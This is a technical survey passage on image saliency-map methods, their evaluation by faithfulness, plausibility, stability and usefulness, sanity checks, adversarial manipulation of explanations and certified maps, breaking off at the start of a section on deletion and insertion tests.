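# How reliable pixel-level saliency maps are and how their success is measured

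## What a saliency map is and what it claims

A saliency map is a grid of numbers showing how important each pixel, or each small patch, of an image is to one output of an image model. Software usually draws the grid as a heat map over the picture, with the warmest colours on the highest numbers. Researchers also call it a sensitivity map, pixel attribution map or heatmap. Saliency maps belong to explainable AI, a field that tries to account for the outputs of models too complex to read directly. Developers use the maps to look for faults in a model or its training data, and researchers have proposed them to help doctors decide whether to rely on a computer's reading of a scan.

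An attribution method takes a model and an input and returns importance scores for the input's features, which for an image are its pixels. The nine methods described below date from 2013 to 2018, and most are still standard. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compared eleven methods on a convolutional network, a vision transformer and the vision-language model CLIP. Six of the eleven are among the nine described below, and the other five are variants of integrated gradients.

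Every saliency map implies that the marked pixels drove the output, but "drove" has no single agreed meaning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a method must divide a single prediction among all the features, which can be done in infinitely many ways. They add that importance has no rigorous mathematical definition. Each method therefore uses its own definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the choices a method can build in, including what counts as the absence of a feature and which reference input to compare the prediction with.

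### The classifier and its class scores

An image classifier takes an image and returns one number for each class it knows. Write the image as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where each $x_i$ is the brightness of one pixel in one colour. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. The network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

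$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

A method can explain either $S_c$ or $P_c$. The choice matters because $P_c$ can rise when the scores of other classes fall, even if $S_c$ does not change. Below, $f(x)$ stands for whichever output the method explains.

A class-specific map explains the score of one chosen class. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a network that reported both sheep and a cow in a photograph of several sheep. Their map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep, and their map for "cow" highlighted a black one. They suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training data.

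### Methods that use gradients

The gradient of a score is the list of its slopes: for each input value, how fast the score changes when that value changes slightly. Backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that training also relies on, computes all the slopes at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this into a saliency map. Near a given image $x_0$ the score is approximately linear,

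$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

and the size of each weight in $w$ ranks the input values. Each pixel has three weights, one per colour, so the method keeps the largest in absolute value: $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$ for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The absolute value discards the sign, and with it the information whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

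Plain gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the slopes fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved from one image to another that looks identical to a human eye, and found that the slopes for a single pixel changed strongly on the way although the network classified every image in between correctly. SmoothGrad averages the fluctuation out. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes a gradient map $M_c$ for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

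$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They preferred the maps made with noise of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range, and saw little change when they used more than 50 copies.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, z)$: they let a positive value through and replace a negative one with zero. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, block it also where the returning signal $R$ is negative:

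$$R_{\text{out}} = R_{\text{in}} \quad \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } R_{\text{in}} > 0, \qquad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Guided backpropagation produces a much sharper map than the plain gradient, but the map is no longer a true gradient, and it leaves out evidence against the class. It also changes little with the class being explained. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a picture of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for either animal.

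Integrated gradients adds a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that stands for "feature absent", often a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fade the baseline into the image along a straight line, add up the slopes met on the way and multiply by the distance each input value has travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

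A computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value, a black pixel always gets zero attribution when the baseline is black, even if it belongs to a black ball that the network has recognised correctly.

Grad-CAM stays inside the network. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a grid of responses, called a feature map. Selvaraju and colleagues take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. They average the slopes of the class score over each grid of $Z$ cells to get one weight per filter, then add the weighted grids and keep the positive part:

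$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, a widely used network of the time, Grad-CAM produces a 14 × 14 grid. In a 224 × 224 image, each cell corresponds to a block 16 pixels wide. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which produces the smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture.

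### Methods that cover parts of the image

The remaining four methods need no access to the network's interior. They hide parts of the image and watch the output. The oldest is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The importance of a patch $R$ is the loss it causes:

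$$A_R(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } R \text{ greyed out})$$

When a Pomeranian's face was covered, their network changed its prediction to "tennis ball", an object that was also in the picture. In a photograph of a car, the strongest filter responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore does not prove that the prediction depends on it.

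RISE hides many parts at once, at random. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 where a pixel stays visible and 0 where it turns black, and let $\odot$ denote multiplication pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel $i$ as the expected output over all masks that leave it visible:

$$S(i) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\,]$$

They draw several thousand masks or fewer, weight each by the network's output for the masked image, and average them. Switching pixels on and off individually would give an astronomical number of possible masks, and tiny changes to the image could greatly change the network's output. They therefore draw small masks, enlarge them by interpolation and shift them at random, which gives each pixel its own value while keeping the map smooth.

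LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the complicated one around a single image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed in this order:

1. Cut the image into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels.
2. Switch random sets of superpixels off by greying them out, and record the model's output each time.
3. Give each altered image $z$ a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, which is larger the closer $z$ lies to the original.
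4. Fit a linear model $g$ to the recorded outputs by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ lists which superpixels were on, and allow only a fixed number of superpixels to have a coefficient.

The coefficients are the importance numbers. They depend on the segmentation in step 1, since LIME can never mark less than a whole superpixel. LIME uses the *Quick-Shift* segmentation algorithm by default, but there are others, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compares the explanations that different algorithms give on malaria images. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a more basic limit: if a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no choice of present and absent patches can express the reason.

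SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when it knows only the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

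The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. A network cannot run on half an image, so computing $v(S)$ requires filling in the missing features. Lundberg and Lee average over the values those features could take or, more crudely, insert their mean. The pixels of a 100 × 100 image can be added in 10,000! orders, far too many to try, so their Kernel SHAP estimates the Shapley values with the same kind of linear fit as LIME but a different weighting. On images, its users generally treat superpixels as the features.

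These four methods share a structure. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 methods by how each removes features, which model behaviour it studies and how it summarises the results as one number per feature. In their table, occlusion and RISE differ only in how they summarise the results. Occlusion removes each region on its own, while RISE averages the model's output when the region is included.

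The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all compute a number for each pixel. Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME compute a number for each coarse region and spread it over the pixels inside, and SHAP usually does the same on images. RISE lies in between, because it gives each pixel its own number but its coarse masks blur those numbers. Any fine detail in maps from these coarser methods comes from how the map is drawn, not from measurements of single pixels.

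### Two pixels, several answers

A function of two pixels is enough to make the methods part ways. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of this form:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

The output $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as the sum of the pixels rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. It is 1 for the image $(1, 1)$ and 0 for the baseline $(0, 0)$.

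At $(1,1)$ the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 for both pixels. Occluding either pixel alone leaves the output at 1, since $f(0,1) = f(1,0) = 1$, so occlusion also scores both pixels 0. Yet the output falls to 0 when both are occluded, so together the two pixels account for all of it.

Integrated gradients follows the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, on which both pixels have the value $\alpha$. The slope for each pixel is 1 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that, so its integral is $1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The method multiplies this by each pixel's change in value, which is 1, so each pixel gets 0.5.

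We can work out the other methods in the same way, setting missing pixels to 0 in each. We assume that the four on-off combinations of the pixels are equally likely for RISE and equally weighted for LIME.

| Method | Unit that gets a score | Score of each pixel here | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pixel | 0 | Slope of the output at this image |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | Almost 0 | Average slope close to this image |
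| Guided backpropagation | Pixel | 0 | Slope after removal of negative signals |
| Integrated gradients | Pixel | 0.5 | Share of the change from baseline to image |
| Grad-CAM | Cell of a coarse grid | None, as there are no feature maps | Filter responses weighted for one class |
| Occlusion | Patch | 0 | Loss when this patch alone disappears |
| RISE | Pixel, through coarse masks | 1 | Average output while the pixel is visible |
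| LIME | Superpixel | 0.5 | Coefficient in a linear imitation of the model |
| SHAP | Pixel or superpixel | 0.5 | Average gain when the feature arrives |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. A score of 0 is right if the question is whether the output would change if this pixel alone disappeared, and 0.5 is reasonable if the question is how much of the output this pixel accounts for. The same problem can arise with photographs. If a picture shows two dogs, covering either one may not change the score for "dog", and an occlusion map made with a small patch would then mark neither dog as important.

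Equal scores can also have different meanings. LIME's fitted model here is $0.25 + 0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2$, which predicts 1.25 for the full image instead of the true output of 1, while the SHAP values add up to exactly 1. RISE's score of 1 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores, because a third pixel that the function ignores would get 0.75.

Integrated gradients and SHAP can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value and so determines the result. The Shapley rule assigns half to each pixel because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from the baseline to their actual values. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

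### Four things called success

A paper's claim that a saliency method works may mean that the maps are faithful, plausible, stable or useful to a person. Researchers have devised many competing scores for these qualities, and a method can do well on one quality and badly on another.

A map is faithful to the degree that it marks what drives the model's output, whether or not it looks sensible to people. "Drives" has several meanings, so anyone testing faithfulness has to choose one. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as their reference. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with those maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. That ordering holds when occlusion is the reference. By the same standard, the 0.5 from integrated gradients on the two-pixel function would be misplaced credit.

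Plausibility is the degree to which a map marks what a person would consider relevant. Much of the early work relied on it. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that there was no ground truth to test against, and inspected 200 images for "visual coherence", meaning highlights on the object and not the background. They also acknowledged that the specks in a plain gradient map might faithfully show what the network does. Petsiuk and colleagues object to judging maps against human markings because a network may recognise cows by the grass or cars by the road. Comparing a map with the outline of the car would then penalise the map for being correct.

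Stability is the degree to which a map stays the same under small changes to the image that leave the output unchanged. Kowsar and colleagues measure it as the largest change in the map that any disturbance up to a fixed size can cause. A stable map is easier to rely on, but a procedure that drew the same blob in the middle of every photograph would be perfectly stable and carry no information about the model. The plain gradient is unstable because the slope itself changes sharply between near-identical images, but it is still an accurate measure of that slope.

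Usefulness is about what people can do with the map, such as predicting the model's next output or noticing that it is about to fail. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowd workers maps from two networks that had made the same correct prediction, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation combined, and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. The maps helped workers choose the more accurate network, but the workers may simply have preferred the one with tidier pictures, so the result is weak evidence of faithfulness.

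The difference between faithfulness and plausibility is clearest when a model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model was meant to learn. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 results of an image search for each word. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They seem to have been faithful to the model, although they would look wrong to someone who expects it to rely on a white coat or a stethoscope. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%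 on a more balanced test. The errors and the improvement both support the view that the network used gender, although neither confirms the maps pixel by pixel.

Suppose another method, applied to the same biased network, had highlighted the coat and the stethoscope. Most viewers would have found that map reassuring, but it would have been unfaithful. Such a map can arise even if the network's reasoning contributes nothing to it. Smilkov and colleagues note that some methods multiply their numbers by the brightness of the image, so a sharp edge in the photograph can reappear in the map even if the underlying numbers contain no edge. The outline of a white coat against a dark wall could appear this way. When a map looks odd, either the model or the attribution method may be at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues observe that the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart.

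## Tests that alter the model or the image and compare the maps

Researchers try to separate faults of the saliency method from faults of the model by changing one thing and comparing the maps before and after. A faithful map should change when the model changes but stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes, such as noise too faint to see.

### Scrambling the weights and shuffling the labels

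A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a saliency map that depends on that learning should change when random numbers replace those weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by comparing maps of the same image from a trained network and from a copy with randomized weights. If the two maps match, the saliency method cannot help anyone debug the trained network, because a network that had learned nothing would produce the same map.

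In the cascading version of the test, they scrambled the layer nearest the output first and worked down towards the image, making a new map at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. In another version, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

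In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They point out that if a method produced the same maps of CT scans whether the network was trained on true or random diagnoses, it would not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

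They compared maps in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation of the signed values, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.
- The same correlation after dropping the signs.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of a picture.

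| Method | After scrambling the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |

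Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass but guided backpropagation fails. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also fails.

The result for integrated gradients depends on the measure. The correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers of Inception v3 were randomized. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the bird in the picture was still visible after several steps of randomization. This happens because the method multiplies the slopes by each pixel's distance from a baseline. With a black baseline, an MNIST digit stands out from its black background whatever the slopes are. Gradient × input, a simpler method that multiplies each slope by the pixel's value, behaves the same way. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the slopes with random numbers, the structure of the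 image still dominated the product.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. Its pictures looked strikingly like some saliency maps. Guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most, and these were the methods that changed least in the tests. To see where the edges come from, they analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$ whose output is the sum of the filter's ReLU responses over the image. The slope at pixel $p$ is

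$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in B(p)} a_q\, w_{q-p}$$

where $B(p)$ is the 3 × 3 block of pixels centred on $p$, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter weight at the position of $q$ in that block, and $a_q$ is 1 if the filter's response at $q$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In a uniform area all nine values of $a$ are the same, so the slope does not vary from pixel to pixel. Near an edge the values differ and the slope changes. The edge therefore appears in the map even if the filter is random.

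A map that looks like an edge drawing can still depend on the network's weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, which produces such maps, and compares its maps from a trained network with those from a fully randomised one on 100 ImageNet images. The correlation between the maps was 0.278, and the overlap (the area marked in both maps divided by the area marked in either) was 0.042. Both figures are low, but Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for passing, and overlap also tends to be low when the marked regions are small.

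### Results that depend on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. The two networks' maps can then agree even if the saliency method is not at fault. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

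They describe the task as a confounder, a hidden common cause, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses. Let $h(x; M)$ be the map of image $x$ for model $M$, let $M_t$ be a network trained on task $t$, and let $M'$ be a random one. They propose to average the difference between the maps over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(h(x; M_t) - h(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

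Testing on a single natural task uses only one term of this sum. To supply others, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network must ignore part of the image. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and a second to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both differed from the random network's map. This held for guided backpropagation as well as the plain gradient.

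A repeat of the exercise used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy and its maps marked only the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both photographs.

This evidence consists of example maps for only two methods, without similarity scores. It is enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, but it does not help someone who uses the method on an ordinary photograph of one object, where the maps for a trained network and a broken one may look the same. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes more narrowly that a failed weight test shows how strongly the network's architecture shapes the maps for that combination of method and task.

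A method's score can also depend on the network it explains. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to object detectors, which are networks that find objects in a scene and draw boxes around them. They scrambled the weights of three detectors and judged the maps for 15 images by six visual criteria, with a best possible score of 7. They tested integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, an older detector. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1.

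Part of the difference arises because EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to block and reduces to the plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, the scrambled weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM between maps, even though the pattern had shifted across the image. The overall verdict is less clear, because Padmanabhan and colleagues write in their discussion that every method passes the weight test, but in their conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. They ran the shuffled-label test only on SSD.

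### Why passing is not enough

A method whose maps never depend on the model cannot be faithful to it, so some sensitivity to the weights is necessary. However, Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both randomisation tests and still be uninformative. For example, a procedure could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and paint the resulting noise over the image. Any change to the weights would produce an entirely different map, so the procedure would pass easily, but its maps would not show which pixels matter.

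The tests also give no basis for choosing between definitions of importance. The plain gradient passes, but it scores both pixels of the two-pixel function 0, while integrated gradients scores each 0.5. Yona and Greenfeld add that a carefully designed test may be too weak to rank methods, since both methods they tested passed.

Later work treats the weight test as one check among several. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists variants that scramble the weights from the top layer down or from the bottom layer up, and one that averages the results over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the test to the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) on the test's limitations.

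### Measuring stability

The opposite kind of test leaves the model alone and disturbs the image slightly. A stability score needs a rule for choosing the disturbed images and a measure of how far the map moves. A common choice is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image:

$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

Here $x'$ runs over nearby images with the same predicted class. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use two other scores. On the input side they add random noise and compute the SSIM between the old map and the new one. On the output side they use relative output stability (ROS), which compares the relative change in the map with the change in the list of class scores $S$:

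$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\lVert \frac{h(x)-h(x')}{h(x)} \big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert S(x)-S(x')\rVert,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero, and a lower ROS is better. Because the class scores are in the denominator, ROS can get worse when the map changes as much as before but the class scores change less.

Adding random noise to the image is a lenient test of a saliency map's stability. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that no finite sample of random disturbances can cover every direction in which an image can change. A stricter test is to search for the disturbance that changes the map most.

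### Attacks that move the map and keep the prediction

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) ran such a search against the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. They altered a photograph over 300 small steps to change its map as much as possible. They kept every pixel value within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original and accepted only results with the same predicted class. One version lowered the scores of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third shifted importance to a chosen region. In a photograph that the network correctly classified as a trailer truck, the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

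They tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and found integrated gradients the hardest of the three methods to attack. Even random noise with $\epsilon = 8$ left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000. Random noise kept the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so a viewer would see less damage than that percentage implies. The deliberate attacks changed the shape too.

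The number of pixels helps to explain why such small changes suffice. For a one-layer model $f(x) = g(w^\top x)$, a disturbance $\delta$ changes each pixel's slope by a relative amount of about

$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

If every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For a vector of 150,528 equal weights with length 1, that sum is about 388, so many invisible pixel changes add up to a large change in $w^\top\delta$. In this simple model, all slopes change by the same factor, so the map keeps its pattern. A deep network combines many such units, and the pattern shifts when some of them change more than others.

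Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map. Given a target map $h^t$, they searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert P(x') - P(x)\rVert^2$$

where $P$ is the list of class probabilities and $\gamma$ sets how strictly they must stay the same. They made a photograph of a dog produce the map of a cat, and made another image produce a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked six methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the typical change in the output was around 0.001. The methods included integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units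 of each layer.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed maps without any search. They took a network trained on MNIST images with values from 0 to 1, and built a twin for the same images with 1 subtracted from every value. The twin has the same weights, and its first-layer bias cancels the shift $m$:

$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

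The two networks therefore give identical outputs for every digit. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation also produced identical maps for both networks, but gradient × input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients produced identical maps with a black baseline but not with a baseline of zeros. Zero means black in the original images and white in the shifted ones, so the method compared the digit with a different baseline image in each network.

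A black baseline only partly solves the problem. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard image instead of a uniform shift, the checkerboard appeared in the maps with both baselines. SmoothGrad did not help, because it averages the maps another method makes from noisy copies of the image, and so has the same weakness as that method. The researchers suggest normalising the data before making maps, which removes the problem for some methods and some kinds of shift.

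### Unstable method or unstable model

In the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, both networks respond identically to every digit, so the differences between their maps must come from the method or the user's choice of baseline rather than from the networks.

The attacks on single images are harder to judge. Ghorbani and colleagues deny that their attacks broke the methods, arguing that the gradient really is different at the altered image and the map correctly reflects the network's fragility. The analysis by Dombrowski and colleagues supports this view. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it greatly changes the gradient's direction but leaves the output unchanged.

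That defence holds only for users who want the slope at one point. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two slides look the same and both are classified as malignant, the doctor needs their maps to point to the same tissue. A map can show the local slope correctly and still fail to do this, and an attacker could exploit the failure without changing the diagnosis. Instability is therefore a fault when the user wants the evidence that similar images share.

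### Smoother maps and smoother networks

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed to smooth the surface when making the map. They replace each ReLU with the softplus function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which has a rounded bend in place of the sharp corner, and prove that the change in the normalised gradient between two images on the surface is at most

$$\beta\, C\, d$$

where $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. A smaller $\beta$ gives a tighter limit. Lowering it largely undid the manipulations in their experiments and needed one backward pass, against 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. The price is that the map now describes a rounded copy of the network, while the original still makes the predictions.

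*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* also changes the saliency method and leaves the network unchanged. In a search for the worst disturbance, its maps were the most stable on every ImageNet network and every score tested, on average by a factor of about 90 over the next-best method. The search could have missed a worse disturbance, so this is strong evidence of stability but not a guarantee.

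Another approach is to train a smoother network. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) trained an MNIST classifier against attacks on its own gradient maps, which made the maps much steadier with little loss of accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues tried a related idea, combining adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to raise its error, with a block that blurs the feature maps near the start of the network. They tested it on harder images from Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). The table gives accuracy in percent and the ROS of plain gradient maps.

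| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, adversarial with blur | ROS, ordinary training | ROS, adversarial | ROS, adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps steadier under random noise, and blurring improved them further. ROS got worse with adversarial training, and blurring reversed only part of the decline. Some of that decline may come from how ROS is calculated, since adversarial training tends to steady the class scores in the denominator. Replacing the blur with a median filter gave better results than ordinary training on Fashion MNIST and ImageNette, but not on CIFAR-10.

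The blurred network is much less accurate, and users may not notice. When 65 graduate students looked at plain gradient maps from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 and rated how far they agreed that they trusted the classification, the ordinary network scored 2.02 out of 5 and the blurred one 3.14, although the blurred one was about ten percentage points less accurate.

Vision transformers, which weigh image patches against one another through attention, need different treatment. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that the robustness of attention-based maps depends on how evenly the network spreads its attention. In one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, replacing the usual softmax attention with another form made the maps harder to attack.

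### Certified maps

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no disturbance up to a stated size can change the result. Levine and colleagues had guaranteed a minimum overlap between the top-ranked pixels before and after an attack. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee for each pixel, and their procedure works with any attribution method:

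1. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image 100 times and make a map each time.
2. In each map, mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if it has the same mark in more than a share $\tau$ of all noisy copies, as judged from the 100 samples by a statistical test.
4. Leave every other pixel without a verdict.

The certified marks then hold for every disturbance whose total length is below

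$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is about 0.10, and the guarantee has a confidence of 99.9%.

A radius of 0.10 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, each value can change by only 0.00026, or about one fifteenth of a brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a total change of length about 12, far beyond the certified radius. The certificate applies only to the map built from noisy copies, not to the method's original map.

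Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. For maps computed at the input pixels, RISE had the most certified pixels and LRP came next. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients had almost none. When they computed the maps at the network's last spatial layer instead, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest certification rates on ResNet-18, because both produced nearly the same grid pattern for every noisy copy of an image. In mosaics of four photographs, those certified pixels fell on the photograph of the target class no more often than chance.

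## Tests that remove pixels and watch the output

To test whether a saliency map marks the right pixels, researchers remove the pixels it ranks highest and watch the model's output. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall faster than it would if they removed other pixels. Scrambling the network's weights can't test this, though it can show that the map depends on the network.

### Deletion and insertion

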